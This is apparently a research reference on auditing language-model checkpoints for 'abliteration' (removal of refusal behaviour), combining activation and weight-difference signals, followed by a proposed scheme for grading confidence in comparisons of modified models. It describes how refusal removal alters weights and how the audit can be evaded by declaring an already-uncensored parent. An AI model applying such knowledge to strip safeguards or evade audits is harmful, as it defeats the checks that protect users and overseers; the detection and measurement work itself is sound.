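Testers can check whether someone has removed a model's refusals by sending it harmful requests and reading the answers, but this is slow, produces harmful text and covers only the requests they included. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) instead combines a measurement of the model's activations with one of its weights, comparing both with the parent model. This audit distinguished uncensored models from harmless edits well, but it depends on having the right parent, and many of its flags would be false alarms if edited models were rare.

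### The activation gap

A model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, and abliteration usually targets that difference. Hurtado measured the difference with 500 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a harmful request with a harmless one that began with the same verb and covered a related topic, so that the difference would reflect refusal more than wording.

At each layer of the parent model, Hurtado subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. The result is the parent's refusal direction at that layer. The gap is the distance between the two averages along that direction, averaged over roughly the middle third of the layers:

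$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell} r_\ell \cdot (x_\ell - y_\ell) \qquad\qquad \rho = \frac{\text{gap of the tested model}}{\text{gap of the parent}}$$

The sum runs over the *n* middle layers. At layer *ℓ*, *x* and *y* are the model's average activations at the last token of the harmful and harmless prompts, and *r* is the parent's refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product measures how much of the difference between *x* and *y* lies along that direction.

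If the parent's gap is 8 and the tested model's is 2, *ρ* is 0.25. A value near 1 suggests refusal is intact, and a value near 0 suggests someone has removed it. Dividing by the parent's gap makes *ρ* comparable between model families whose activations differ in scale.

### The concentration of the weight change

The second signal adapts an idea from *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025). Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and found that the strongest directions in the difference corresponded to newly learned behaviour. By monitoring activations along those directions, they could detect when a model was responding to a hidden trigger. Hurtado uses only the concentration of the change, meaning the share that lies in its strongest direction.

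Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of simple components, each with its own direction and a strength called a singular value. Hurtado calculates

$$E_1 = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{m \in W}\frac{\sigma_1^2(\Delta W_m)}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2(\Delta W_m)}$$

where Δ*W*_m is the difference between the parent's and the tested model's versions of matrix *m*, *σ*₁ is the largest singular value of that difference, and *W* is a set of matrices from the middle layers. If a change has three components with strengths 3, 1 and 1, the share is 9/(9 + 1 + 1), or 0.82. Ten equally strong components would give 0.1.

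Standard abliteration removes one direction from each matrix, so it should score close to 1. The calculation treats each matrix separately, so an edit that removes a different direction in every layer can also score close to 1. An edit with two equally strong components in every matrix would score 0.5.

### Why the signals make different mistakes

Hurtado first tried each signal alone with a cut-off of 0.5. The activation gap caught 63% of uncensored models and wrongly flagged 14% of harmless edits. The weight signal caught 90% but wrongly flagged 22%.

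The gap misses some edits because it is measured along only one direction per layer, while refusal can depend on several. According to Hurtado, this is why it misses some models made with Heretic. It can also fail on models that reason in writing before they answer, because the reasoning may determine whether they refuse, and it comes after the point where Hurtado measures the activations.

The weight signal responds to any concentrated edit, whatever its purpose. After Hurtado trained an abliterated model to refuse again, it refused every test prompt, but *E*₁ was still 1.0. None of the harmlessly edited models in the main test had been trained to refuse more, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in a collection that contains such models.

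In another check, removing a direction at right angles to the refusal direction left *ρ* at about 0.99, while *E*₁ was 1.0. The edited model still refused, so the gap correctly indicated that refusal was intact, and a flag from the weight signal would have been a false alarm. Hurtado interprets this result too favourably, as a case where the weight signal detects something the gap misses.

To combine the signals, Hurtado converts each to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for a reference group of models, and adds them:

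$$s = z(-\rho) + z(E_1)$$

Because of the minus sign, a high score is suspicious on both measures. In the following invented example, *ρ* has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4 in the reference group, and *E*₁ has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Model | *ρ* | *E*₁ | *z*(−*ρ*) | *z*(*E*₁) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard abliteration | 0.2 | 0.90 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
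| Abliteration that the gap misses | 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.5 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| Harmless merge | 1.0 | 0.70 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmless fine-tune | 1.0 | 0.30 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

A cut-off of 0.5 on the gap alone would miss the second model, and the same cut-off on the weight signal alone would wrongly flag the third. Any threshold between −0.5 and 1.3 on the sum of the two signals classifies all four models correctly.

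Removing refusal lowers *ρ* and raises *E*₁, so we would expect a negative correlation between them if both signals detected the same edits. Hurtado reports a correlation of −0.41 but links it to the signals' complementary strengths. Adding the signals helps because the correlation is far from perfect, so one can be right where the other is wrong.

### The test on 94 checkpoints

Hurtado registered 273 checkpoints from four groups: Qwen, DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Hurtado had to download and run each one on a single workstation, and completed both the behavioural test and the audit for 71. Hurtado used a classifier model, Qwen3Guard, to assess their answers to harmful prompts, and it labelled 57 of the 71 as uncensored. Hurtado excluded the other 14, which still refused. If some of those were failed attempts to remove refusal, they would have been among the hardest cases, because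 their weights had changed but their behaviour hadn't.

The comparison group was a separate set of 37 harmless edits, made up of 26 fine-tunes, nine merges and two instruction-tuned models. The table shows how well each method distinguished these edits from the 57 uncensored models. The last three columns come from a stricter test, in which Hurtado set the threshold without one family and then applied it to that family.

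| Method | AUROC | Detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |
| Activation gap | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
| Weight signal | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |

AUROC, called AUC in the *Stemma* experiment, is here the chance that an uncensored model scores higher than a harmless edit. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless edits that the method clears. The combined score's advantage over the weight signal is not very certain, since the 95% interval for the gain in AUROC runs from 0.005 to 0.09.

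When Hurtado chose the threshold using all 94 models, the audit missed four of the 57 uncensored models and wrongly flagged five of the 37 harmless ones. The paper's abstract puts the four misses beside the results for unseen families, but the 90% detection rate for those families implies about six misses. Some of these families were also less unfamiliar than "unseen" suggests, because two of the four groups are versions of Qwen and one could help to set the threshold for the other.

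The labels seem fairly reliable. A second classifier from another developer agreed with the first on 55 of the 59 checkpoints whose answers Hurtado had saved, even though it judged whether the answers were harmful rather than whether the model had refused.

The harmless group contained no quantised copies, although these are very common on Hugging Face. Rounding errors from quantisation follow no particular direction, so heavy quantisation might mask a concentrated edit in the weight signal. The test can't show how often that would happen.

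### How often a flag would be correct

Suppose a platform audits 1,000 modified models, of which 5% have had their refusals removed. At the rates for unseen families, the audit flags 45 of the 50 uncensored models. It also flags 11% of the other 950, or about 105. Only 45 of the 150 flags are correct:

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.05}{0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.11 \times 0.95} \approx 0.30$$

About 70% of the flags are therefore false alarms, even though the audit catches 90% of the uncensored models. A clean result is more reliable, because only five of the roughly 850 unflagged models are uncensored.

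The 30% is uncertain because Hurtado had only 37 harmless edits. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 3% to 22%. If the detection rate stays at 90%, the share of correct flags could range from about 18% to 61%.

Uncensored models make up much less than 5% of all models on Hugging Face. The site listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Hugging Face (2026) reports more than 2 million public models in 2025. If 0.3% of audited models were uncensored, only about one flag in 40 would be correct. This is a rough illustration, because many of those 2 million are not language models and the audit wouldn't apply to them.

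A flag is stronger evidence for a researcher checking one suspicious release than for a platform that scans everything. If other evidence already suggests a 50% chance that refusal was removed, a flag raises the probability to about 89%. Hurtado recommends treating a flag as a reason for manual review, not for automatic rejection.

### An earlier scan of activations

Hurtado compared the audit with AMS, a tool by Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*. AMS has two tiers. The first needs no parent. It measures how far apart a model's activations are on 16 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each of three safety-related concepts:

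$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The separation is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within each group. A separation above 3.5 passes, and one below 2 is critical. The second tier compares the model with a trusted baseline. It requires the direction between the two groups to have a similarity above 0.8 to the baseline's direction, and the separation to differ from the baseline's by less than 20%.

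Messenger tested 14 models, classifying each with thresholds set on the other 13. The first tier got ten right (71%). One of the four errors was an unedited official Mistral model with a low separation. That low separation matched the model's behaviour, since it rarely refused harmful requests, but a scan without the parent model for comparison cannot distinguish a model that has lost its refusals from one that never had many.

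Two of the others were abliterated releases, mlabonne's Llama 3.1 8B and IlyaGusev's Gemma 2 9B, apparently the same two that Chacón Menke and Tan used in their self-critique study. Messenger found from the model pages that mlabonne had used the standard method, while IlyaGusev reported that it did not work as expected on Gemma 2 and changed it. Separation fell from 5.67 to 3.33 in the Llama release but only from 4.66 to 4.54 in the Gemma release, even though the Gemma model had stopped refusing. These differences weaken Chacón Menke and Tan's assumption that all their models had undergone the same edit.

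Messenger reports that the second tier catches the Gemma release, but the published figures don't clearly support that. At the layer AMS selected, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation fell by about 15%, both within the stated limits. The similarity was as low as 0.70 at other layers, so the result depends on which layer AMS uses.

Neither tier detected the last of the four models, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B that had kept its separation and direction. Hurtado's weight signal might work better on such models, because it stayed high in six full fine-tunes of Qwen even as they became uncensored.

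Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, give another reason not to rely on separation alone. They trained classifiers on the activations of six official models to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. After fine-tuning removed refusal, the same classifiers still had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.995. Three base models without safety training separated the prompts almost as well as their safety-trained versions. A model can therefore distinguish harmful requests internally without refusing them. Messenger found very low separation in two base Llama models by comparing averages, but a trained classifier can find differences that such a comparison misses.

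On Hurtado's models, the first tier of AMS caught 35% of the uncensored models in unseen families, with 6% false alarms. The second caught 42%, with 20% false alarms. The activation gap had a much higher detection rate of 83%, which Hurtado attributes to its comparison with the parent. This can't fully explain the difference, because the second tier of AMS also uses a parent. A more likely reason is that the gap is measured along the parent's refusal direction. AMS finds a new direction for each model, so it can still report a wide separation after an edit has rotated the refusal direction. Hurtado also seems to have scored the second tier only on separation, without Messenger's direction check, so AMS may be able to catch more than 42%.

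### Dependence on a trusted parent

Hurtado's audit can tolerate some honest mistakes about the parent. In one test, Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the pretrained model that the chat model was developed from. *E*₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, still high enough for detection.

A false declaration is a more serious problem. If an uploader names a parent whose refusals have already been removed, the two models will look alike and the audit will find little wrong. This kind of false declaration defeated the audit in both of Hurtado's tests. A determined owner can also evade the audit.

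A researcher should therefore get the parent from its original developer, with a signed hash if one is available, instead of accepting the uploader's choice. If the parent is unknown, comparing the checkpoint's weights with those of official models can suggest candidates. Hurtado also proposes auditing the declared parent itself, but has not tested this.

### What a flag leaves unknown

The audit's flag and two scores do not identify the tool, the settings or any training data. Many edits can produce an *E*₁ near 1, including one that restores refusal. DreamFast had recovered software and several similar edits for comparison, but still could not firmly establish how HauhauCS made its models.

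The weights may contain more information than the audit uses. Zhong and Raghunathan examined the strongest directions of change in official chat models and found signs of training on mathematical problems, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They checked their findings for OLMo against its public training data. A similar analysis of a modified release might suggest which subjects an editor had added, though not the exact data or settings.

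## How to record and grade confidence in a comparison

Even after a good audit, researchers often lack a full account of how a model was modified. They can still draw useful conclusions if they record what they know and don't know about each checkpoint and state their confidence in each claim separately. Medicine, climate science and intelligence analysis have long graded uncertain evidence, and some of their rules suit modified models well.

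### A record for each checkpoint

The record below describes one checkpoint, so a matched pair needs two records. Apart from the edit itself, any line that differs between them could explain a difference in results.

| Field | What to write down | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Account, name, commit and download date | The editor replaces the files, and readers test a different model under the same name |
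| Hashes | One for each weight file, configuration file, tokenizer and chat template | Two researchers wrongly assume that they have the same files |
| Parent | The exact checkpoint and the evidence for it | A difference between two parents looks like an effect of the edit |
| Editor and redistributor | Who changed the weights, and who made this copy | Readers attribute the edit to someone who only compressed the file |
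| Method | General method, tool, version and settings | Two different edits count as the same treatment |
| Other changes | Further training or merging | The effect of new training data looks like an effect of removing refusal |
| Quantisation | Format, and the tool that produced it | Rounding looks like an effect of the edit |
| Chat template | Whose template, and whether the final prompts match | The two models receive different text |
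| Test set-up | Software version, prompts, sampling settings and length limit | A setting produces the difference |
| Judge | Who or what scored the answers, by which rule, and when the researcher fixed the rule | The scoring rule decides the result |
| Runs | Separate edits, independent cases and repeated answers, each counted separately | A lucky or unlucky edit looks like a property of the method |

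On Hugging Face, every change to a repository creates a commit, a saved version with its own identifier. The repository's name alone doesn't identify which version was compared, because an editor can replace the files without changing the name, as huihui-ai has done.

Mismatched hashes can be harmless. The modified Qwen release that Fafuła tested had a different chat template from its parent, but both produced exactly the same text. A mismatch is therefore a reason to compare the final prompts, and the record should include the result as well as the hashes.

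Models in the same quantisation format can also differ in other ways. The two NVFP4 models in Fafuła's pilot were converted with different tools (ModelOpt and llmcompressor). The pair also involved a locally patched chat template and a router (the component that chooses which weights process each token) spliced in after conversion. A record that listed only "NVFP4" for both models would have omitted all of these details.

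Each part of the method needs its own status, because editors often disclose some parts and not others:

- *Stated* means that the editor published it.
- *Inferred* means that a researcher worked it out from other evidence, such as the weights or a link on the release's page.
- *Reproduced* means that someone followed the published account and obtained the same weights, or nearly the same.
- *Unknown* means that there is no usable evidence.

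For the Gemma release that Fafuła tested, the general method (abliteration) is stated, the tool is inferred from code that the editor links to, and the version and settings are unknown. If two sources conflict, the record should include both. For example, the record for huihui-ai's edit of Gemma 4 12B would list the edited layers as 23–28 (stated) and 18–23 (inferred from the weights).

A researcher can record that an editor disclosed a tool and its settings without printing them. An entry such as "settings: stated on the release page, copy saved on 3 May" gives readers enough to judge the comparison and keeps instructions for removing refusal out of a paper about side effects.

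The test set-up should include a check of which model answered. Abliterlitics found that one of its scripts sent questions without naming a model, so on a server hosting several models, the wrong one could have replied. Abliterlitics fixed the script, then confirmed the fix by comparing the answers with those of a model known to be different.

Scoring rules can change the direction of a result. Fafuła counted words of doubt in the models' self-criticism. When the list contained only uncertainty words, the modified Gemma model used 0.95 fewer of them per 100 words than its parent. When the list also included concessive words such as "although", the modified model used 0.43 more. Fafuła had planned to finalize the list before the experiment but did so afterwards, and reports both the delay and the results for each list.

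Automatic judges need the same care. Young cites a study that measured how well several of them agreed with human labels, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Matching refusal phrases scored 0.37, the classifier WildGuard scored 0.61, and language models trained for the task scored about 0.81. Young used WildGuard in his experiment, but points out that nobody has checked it against human labels on edited models.

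"Number of runs" can refer to several counts. Fafuła's thousands of decisions make each checkpoint's measurement more precise, but they don't show how a second edit of the same parent would have turned out.

### What other grading systems offer

Medical reviewers often use GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations endorse or use it. Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, as high, moderate, low or very low. In *Core GRADE 4* (2025), randomised trials start at high and other studies of treatments start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for named reasons, such as bias, imprecise results or disagreement between studies. They can also raise it, for example if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

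One of GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating, indirectness, resembles the problem of an unknown editing method. Evidence is "indirect" if the treatment studied differs from the one the reviewers are asking about. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) also counts evidence as indirect when the treatment is described too vaguely for others to repeat. In its example, published trials of cardiac rehabilitation gave so little detail that the programmes hospitals set up differed substantially from those that had worked in the trials.

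GRADE also requires reviewers to decide exactly which claim they are rating. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) discusses a meta-analysis of corticosteroids for pneumonia that found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval 6 to 52 fewer). The whole interval supports the claim that the drugs prevent some deaths. If the claim is that they prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, the rating drops because part of the interval is below 10.

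The same choice affects Fafuła's results. The modified Gemma model's stated confidence was 0.008 lower than its parent's, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.010, which is good evidence of a fall. But for a reader who cares only about changes of at least 0.05, the right claim is that Gemma's confidence barely changed. Qwen's confidence rose by 0.109, with an interval from 0.097 to 0.120, which is good evidence of a rise larger than 0.05.

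The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) bases confidence on the strength of the evidence and the degree of agreement. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) says that evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of it are consistent. By that standard, the three websites that repeated DreamFast's claim about HauhauCS's software add no evidence for it.

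The IPCC guidance also recommends grading a conditional finding separately from the finding it depends on. In a model comparison, a researcher can be fairly confident that, if the editor used the same method on both models, the parents explain the difference, and still doubt that the editor used the same method.

US intelligence agencies separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, while confidence is how much the analyst trusts the basis for that estimate. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. DreamFast's estimate that HauhauCS probably started from Weidmann's weights (60–65%) is a likelihood. A writer could add in a separate sentence that confidence in this estimate is low, because DreamFast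 had only four new Heretic edits for comparison.

Numbers are safer than words for stating likelihoods, because "likely" means 55–80% in ICD 203 but 66–100% in the IPCC guidance. ICD 203 also requires analysts to state the assumptions their argument depends on and what evidence would change their judgement. Both requirements would be useful in a paper on modified models.

NATO's system for grading intelligence reports rates the source separately from the content. Dragos reproduces the 2003 definitions in *STANAG 2511*. The source's reliability is rated from A to F and the information's credibility from 1 to 6, and the two ratings should be independent. An improbable report from a usually reliable source would be rated B5. Likewise, an editor's reputation shouldn't settle whether a particular statement on a modified model's release page is true.

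The system also has separate codes for "unreliable" (E) and "reliability cannot be judged" (F). An editor who has published nothing before belongs under F. Similarly, an undisclosed method is of unknown quality, not necessarily bad.

The two-part codes are hard to interpret consistently. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people to rate information that carried these codes, and repeated some of the questions. People's answers to the repeated questions were most consistent when the letter and number were moderately similar, and less consistent when the two either conflicted sharply or matched. A written reason is therefore a better guide for readers than a code alone.

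### A proposed scale

The scale below is this reference's own proposal. It borrows from GRADE but should not carry that name, because the GRADE Working Group discourages modified versions of its system. A grade applies to one claim, and a researcher assigns it as follows:

1. Write the claim in full, naming the checkpoints, the measure and the smallest difference that matters.
2. Start at high if someone has made the comparison that the claim requires. Start at low if nobody has.
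3. Lower the grade by one level for each problem in the list below that could realistically change the conclusion.
4. Raise it by one level if other evidence, without the same main weakness, supports the claim, or if the effect grows steadily with the strength of the edit.
5. Count each problem only once, and publish the reasons with the grade.

The problems that lower a grade are:

- The files or the parent are uncertain.
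- The models may have run at different precision or received different text.
- The claim depends on a method that is unknown or only inferred.
- The margin of error crosses the threshold in the claim. If the claim goes beyond one checkpoint, the margin must include variation between repeated edits.
- Another reasonable judge or scoring rule could reverse the result.
- The researcher chose the measure after seeing the results.

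Different claims require different comparisons:

| Claim | Comparison it requires |
|---|---|
| This release differs from its parent | A matched pair |
| One method has worse side effects than another | Both methods, applied to the same parent several times |
| One family is easier to damage than another | The same documented methods, applied to both families |
| Removing refusal causes this change | Documented edits of several parents, with other edits of the same size as a control |

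A matched pair starts at high confidence because the researcher controls what both models receive. Claims about methods and families often start at low confidence because editors choose which models to modify and how, so their published releases are not a controlled experiment. Non-randomised medical studies start at low confidence for the same reason.

The four grades have the following meanings:

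- *High*: a repeat of the test would very probably support the claim.
- *Moderate*: the claim is probably right, but an identified problem could overturn it.
- *Low*: the evidence fits the claim, but a rival explanation is about as plausible.
- *Very low*: the evidence hardly helps to choose between the claim and its rivals.

### Grades for earlier claims

| Claim | Start | Reasons | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
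| Qwen2.5 7B itself, not its edit, explains the release's weak self-critique | Low | Each family had a different editor. Lowered because a single unlucky edit could explain the result | Very low |
| On Fafuła's task, the modified Gemma model is more optimistic than its parent | High | Fafuła checked the files and prompts and predicted the result in advance | High |
| Removing refusal causes this optimism | Low | No documented edit or control, although a second family changed in the same direction | Low |
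| Careless implementation caused about 12% of the Qwen3.5-27B release's lost truthfulness | Low | Nobody knows the smallest possible loss. Lowered because an error of one point could move the figure to −2% or 26% | Very low |
| OpenYourMind's edit caused its release's 22.4-point loss on MMLU-Pro | High | Lowered because the editor may have started from an earlier version of Google's weights | Moderate |
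| HauhauCS edited Qwen3.5-2B with Heretic's code, or with weights made by it | Low | No record or close match in the weights connects them | Low |
| The 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B that Bin Adil and Aamir tested inherited its parent's weights | High | The similarity was 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model | High |
| Hurtado's audit wrongly flags fewer than 15% of harmless edits in unseen families | High | Lowered because the interval runs from 3% to 22% | Moderate |

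The modified Gemma model appears in two rows, with a high grade for a careful measurement and a low grade for its explanation. A single grade would either understate confidence in the measurement or overstate support for the explanation. The grade also depends on how the claim is worded. The interval for Gemma's rise in optimism runs from 8.5 to 16.0 points, so a claim that optimism rose by at least 10 points would get only a moderate grade.

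The IPCC's advice on conditional findings is useful for grading Fafuła's explanation of the confidence reversal. The claim that huihui-ai used the same method for both models gets a low grade, because nobody has compared the two sets of weight changes. If the method was the same, the claim that the parent models explain the reversal gets a moderate grade, because it is based on only one edit of each parent. The full explanation requires both claims to be true, so its grade can be low at most.

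Additional evidence can raise a grade. The claim about HauhauCS's edit of Qwen3.5-2B starts at low, and so would the same claim about its edit of Qwen3-4B. But the changes to Qwen3-4B's weights closely match those in a published Heretic edit. This evidence doesn't depend on the recovered software, so the grade for the Qwen3-4B claim rises to moderate.

### How much uncertainty an unknown method adds

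Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how much an untested version of Gemma 4 12B has lost on MMLU-Pro, without knowing how the editor made it. The researcher can start with the nine full edits with named methods in the Abliterlitics comparison. Their average change was −3.5 points, with a standard deviation of 3.7.

The researcher should also allow for error in the test itself. If that error has a standard deviation of 1 point and is independent of the choice of method, the variances add:

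$$\sqrt{3.7^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.8$$

If the changes follow a normal distribution, about 95% of releases should be within 1.96 standard deviations of the average:

$$-3.5 \pm 1.96 \times 3.8 \approx -11 \text{ to } +4$$

Test error accounts for only about 7% of the total variance. Adding questions to the test would hardly help, because even a perfect test would reduce the standard deviation from 3.8 to 3.7. Finding out how the editor made the release could help much more. Assuming a separate test error of 1 point also counts some of that error twice, because the 3.7 already includes some.

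OpenYourMind's release, whose method is undisclosed, lost 22.4 points, which is about 11 points below the bottom of the interval and five standard deviations below the average. Nine releases are too few to estimate the true average and spread precisely, but allowing for this with a *t*-distribution widens the interval only to about −13 to +6. Even if the researcher includes OpenYourMind's release and repeats the first calculation, the interval runs from about −19 to +8 and still excludes −22.4.

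When a release's method is unknown, the uncertainty is therefore at least as wide as the interval from the named methods. That interval assumes the unknown method resembles the nine known ones, and OpenYourMind's release shows that it may not. The normal distribution also fits poorly. The interval allows for gains of up to 4 points, although none of the nine releases gained anything, and it may understate the risk of a very large loss.

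The calculation also helps compare families. Suppose a Gemma release and a Llama release have each lost points relative to their parents, and both methods are unknown. If methods vary as much on Llama as on Gemma, the standard deviation of the difference between the two losses is 3.8 × √2, or about 5.4 points. Even if neither family were easier to damage, the losses could differ by up to 10.6 points in 95% of such comparisons. A six-point gap would therefore be weak evidence that one family is easier to damage, however precisely the researcher measured it.

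None of this applies to a change that the researcher measured by testing a release against its parent. The margin of error then comes from the test, and not knowing how the release was modified limits only what the researcher can conclude about the cause of the change or about other releases.

### How to report an unknown method

The following examples are invented.

| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
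| "Abliteration lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 4 points." | "This release scored 4 points lower on MMLU-Pro than its parent. We do not know how the editor modified it." |
| "The editor used Heretic." | "The editor does not name a tool. We infer from the changed weights that it was probably Heretic, but we have not reproduced the edit." |
| "Gemma withstands abliteration better than Llama." | "The Gemma release lost less than the Llama release. Different people edited them by unknown methods, so we cannot say whether the parents explain the gap." |
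| "The edit had no side effects." | "We found no change larger than 2 points on three benchmarks. We did not test other abilities." |
| "The method is unknown, so the results are unreliable." | "The unknown method does not affect our measurement of this release. It does prevent us from predicting the behaviour of others." |

These sentences belong next to the result. Readers who see only an abstract or a table will miss a warning in the limitations section and may cite the result as a fact about abliteration.

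Researchers should also avoid expressing ignorance as a probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. If nobody knows whether an editor did extra training, "unknown" is accurate, while "a 50% chance of extra training" suggests evidence that doesn't exist.

### Are the grades too subjective?

In a paper written in 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024) describes US intelligence agencies that agreed on three levels of confidence but not on the criteria for them. All of the agencies put most weight on the quality of sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper also questions whether likelihood and confidence are separate, since it makes little sense to call an event almost certain and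 then express low confidence in that judgement.

Individual raters also disagree. A different scale scores the quality of intelligence reports against the standards in ICD 203. *The ODNI rating scale issues abound* (van Gelder, 2019) reports that agreement was poor when one person did each rating, but improved when researchers combined several people's independent ratings.

Explicit rules won't prevent researchers from disagreeing about grades, because someone still has to decide whether a fault "could realistically change the conclusion", but they do make the source of a disagreement easier to find. If one researcher grades a claim as moderate and another as low, their reasons might show that they disagree only about whether a missing hash matters, and they can try to obtain the hash. If they recorded only the grades, readers couldn't tell why they differed.

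Two people should grade important claims separately and write down their grades before discussing them. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend this for the IPCC because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. If the two still disagree after the discussion, they can publish both grades.

Nobody has tested how consistently people would apply the scale proposed here. A simple trial would be to give ten researchers the same records and claims and compare their grades. If most of the grades were moderate, or the researchers often differed by two levels, the rules would need to change.

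### Who has time to fill in the record?

Many editors are volunteers, and a long form could discourage them from publishing any details. Careful testing also takes a lot of GPU time. The Abliterlitics comparison used about 165 hours over three and a half weeks, including about 42 hours on verification, repeated runs and failures.

Most of the record takes much less effort than that. A script can collect the commit and calculate the hashes, and Abliterlitics compared the weights of every model in its study in about two and a half hours on an ordinary processor. "Unknown" is also an acceptable entry and takes no research.

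The person who makes a claim about how models compare should do most of the work of supporting it. An editor who only shares a model doesn't have to establish how it compares with others. The amount of work can also depend on the claim. A researcher who reports only that a release differs from its parent needs to identify the files and the parent and describe the test conditions, but can leave the method unknown. Attributing the difference to the method requires the whole record.

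GRADE users also needed something simpler, so *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025) introduces a concise guide to its essential parts. For modified models, a short version could cover the commit, parent, method, quantisation and chat template.

Nobody but the editor can easily supply the tool version and settings, and even the editor may not remember them a year later. Writing them down on the day of the edit takes a few minutes, or no time if the software saves them automatically.
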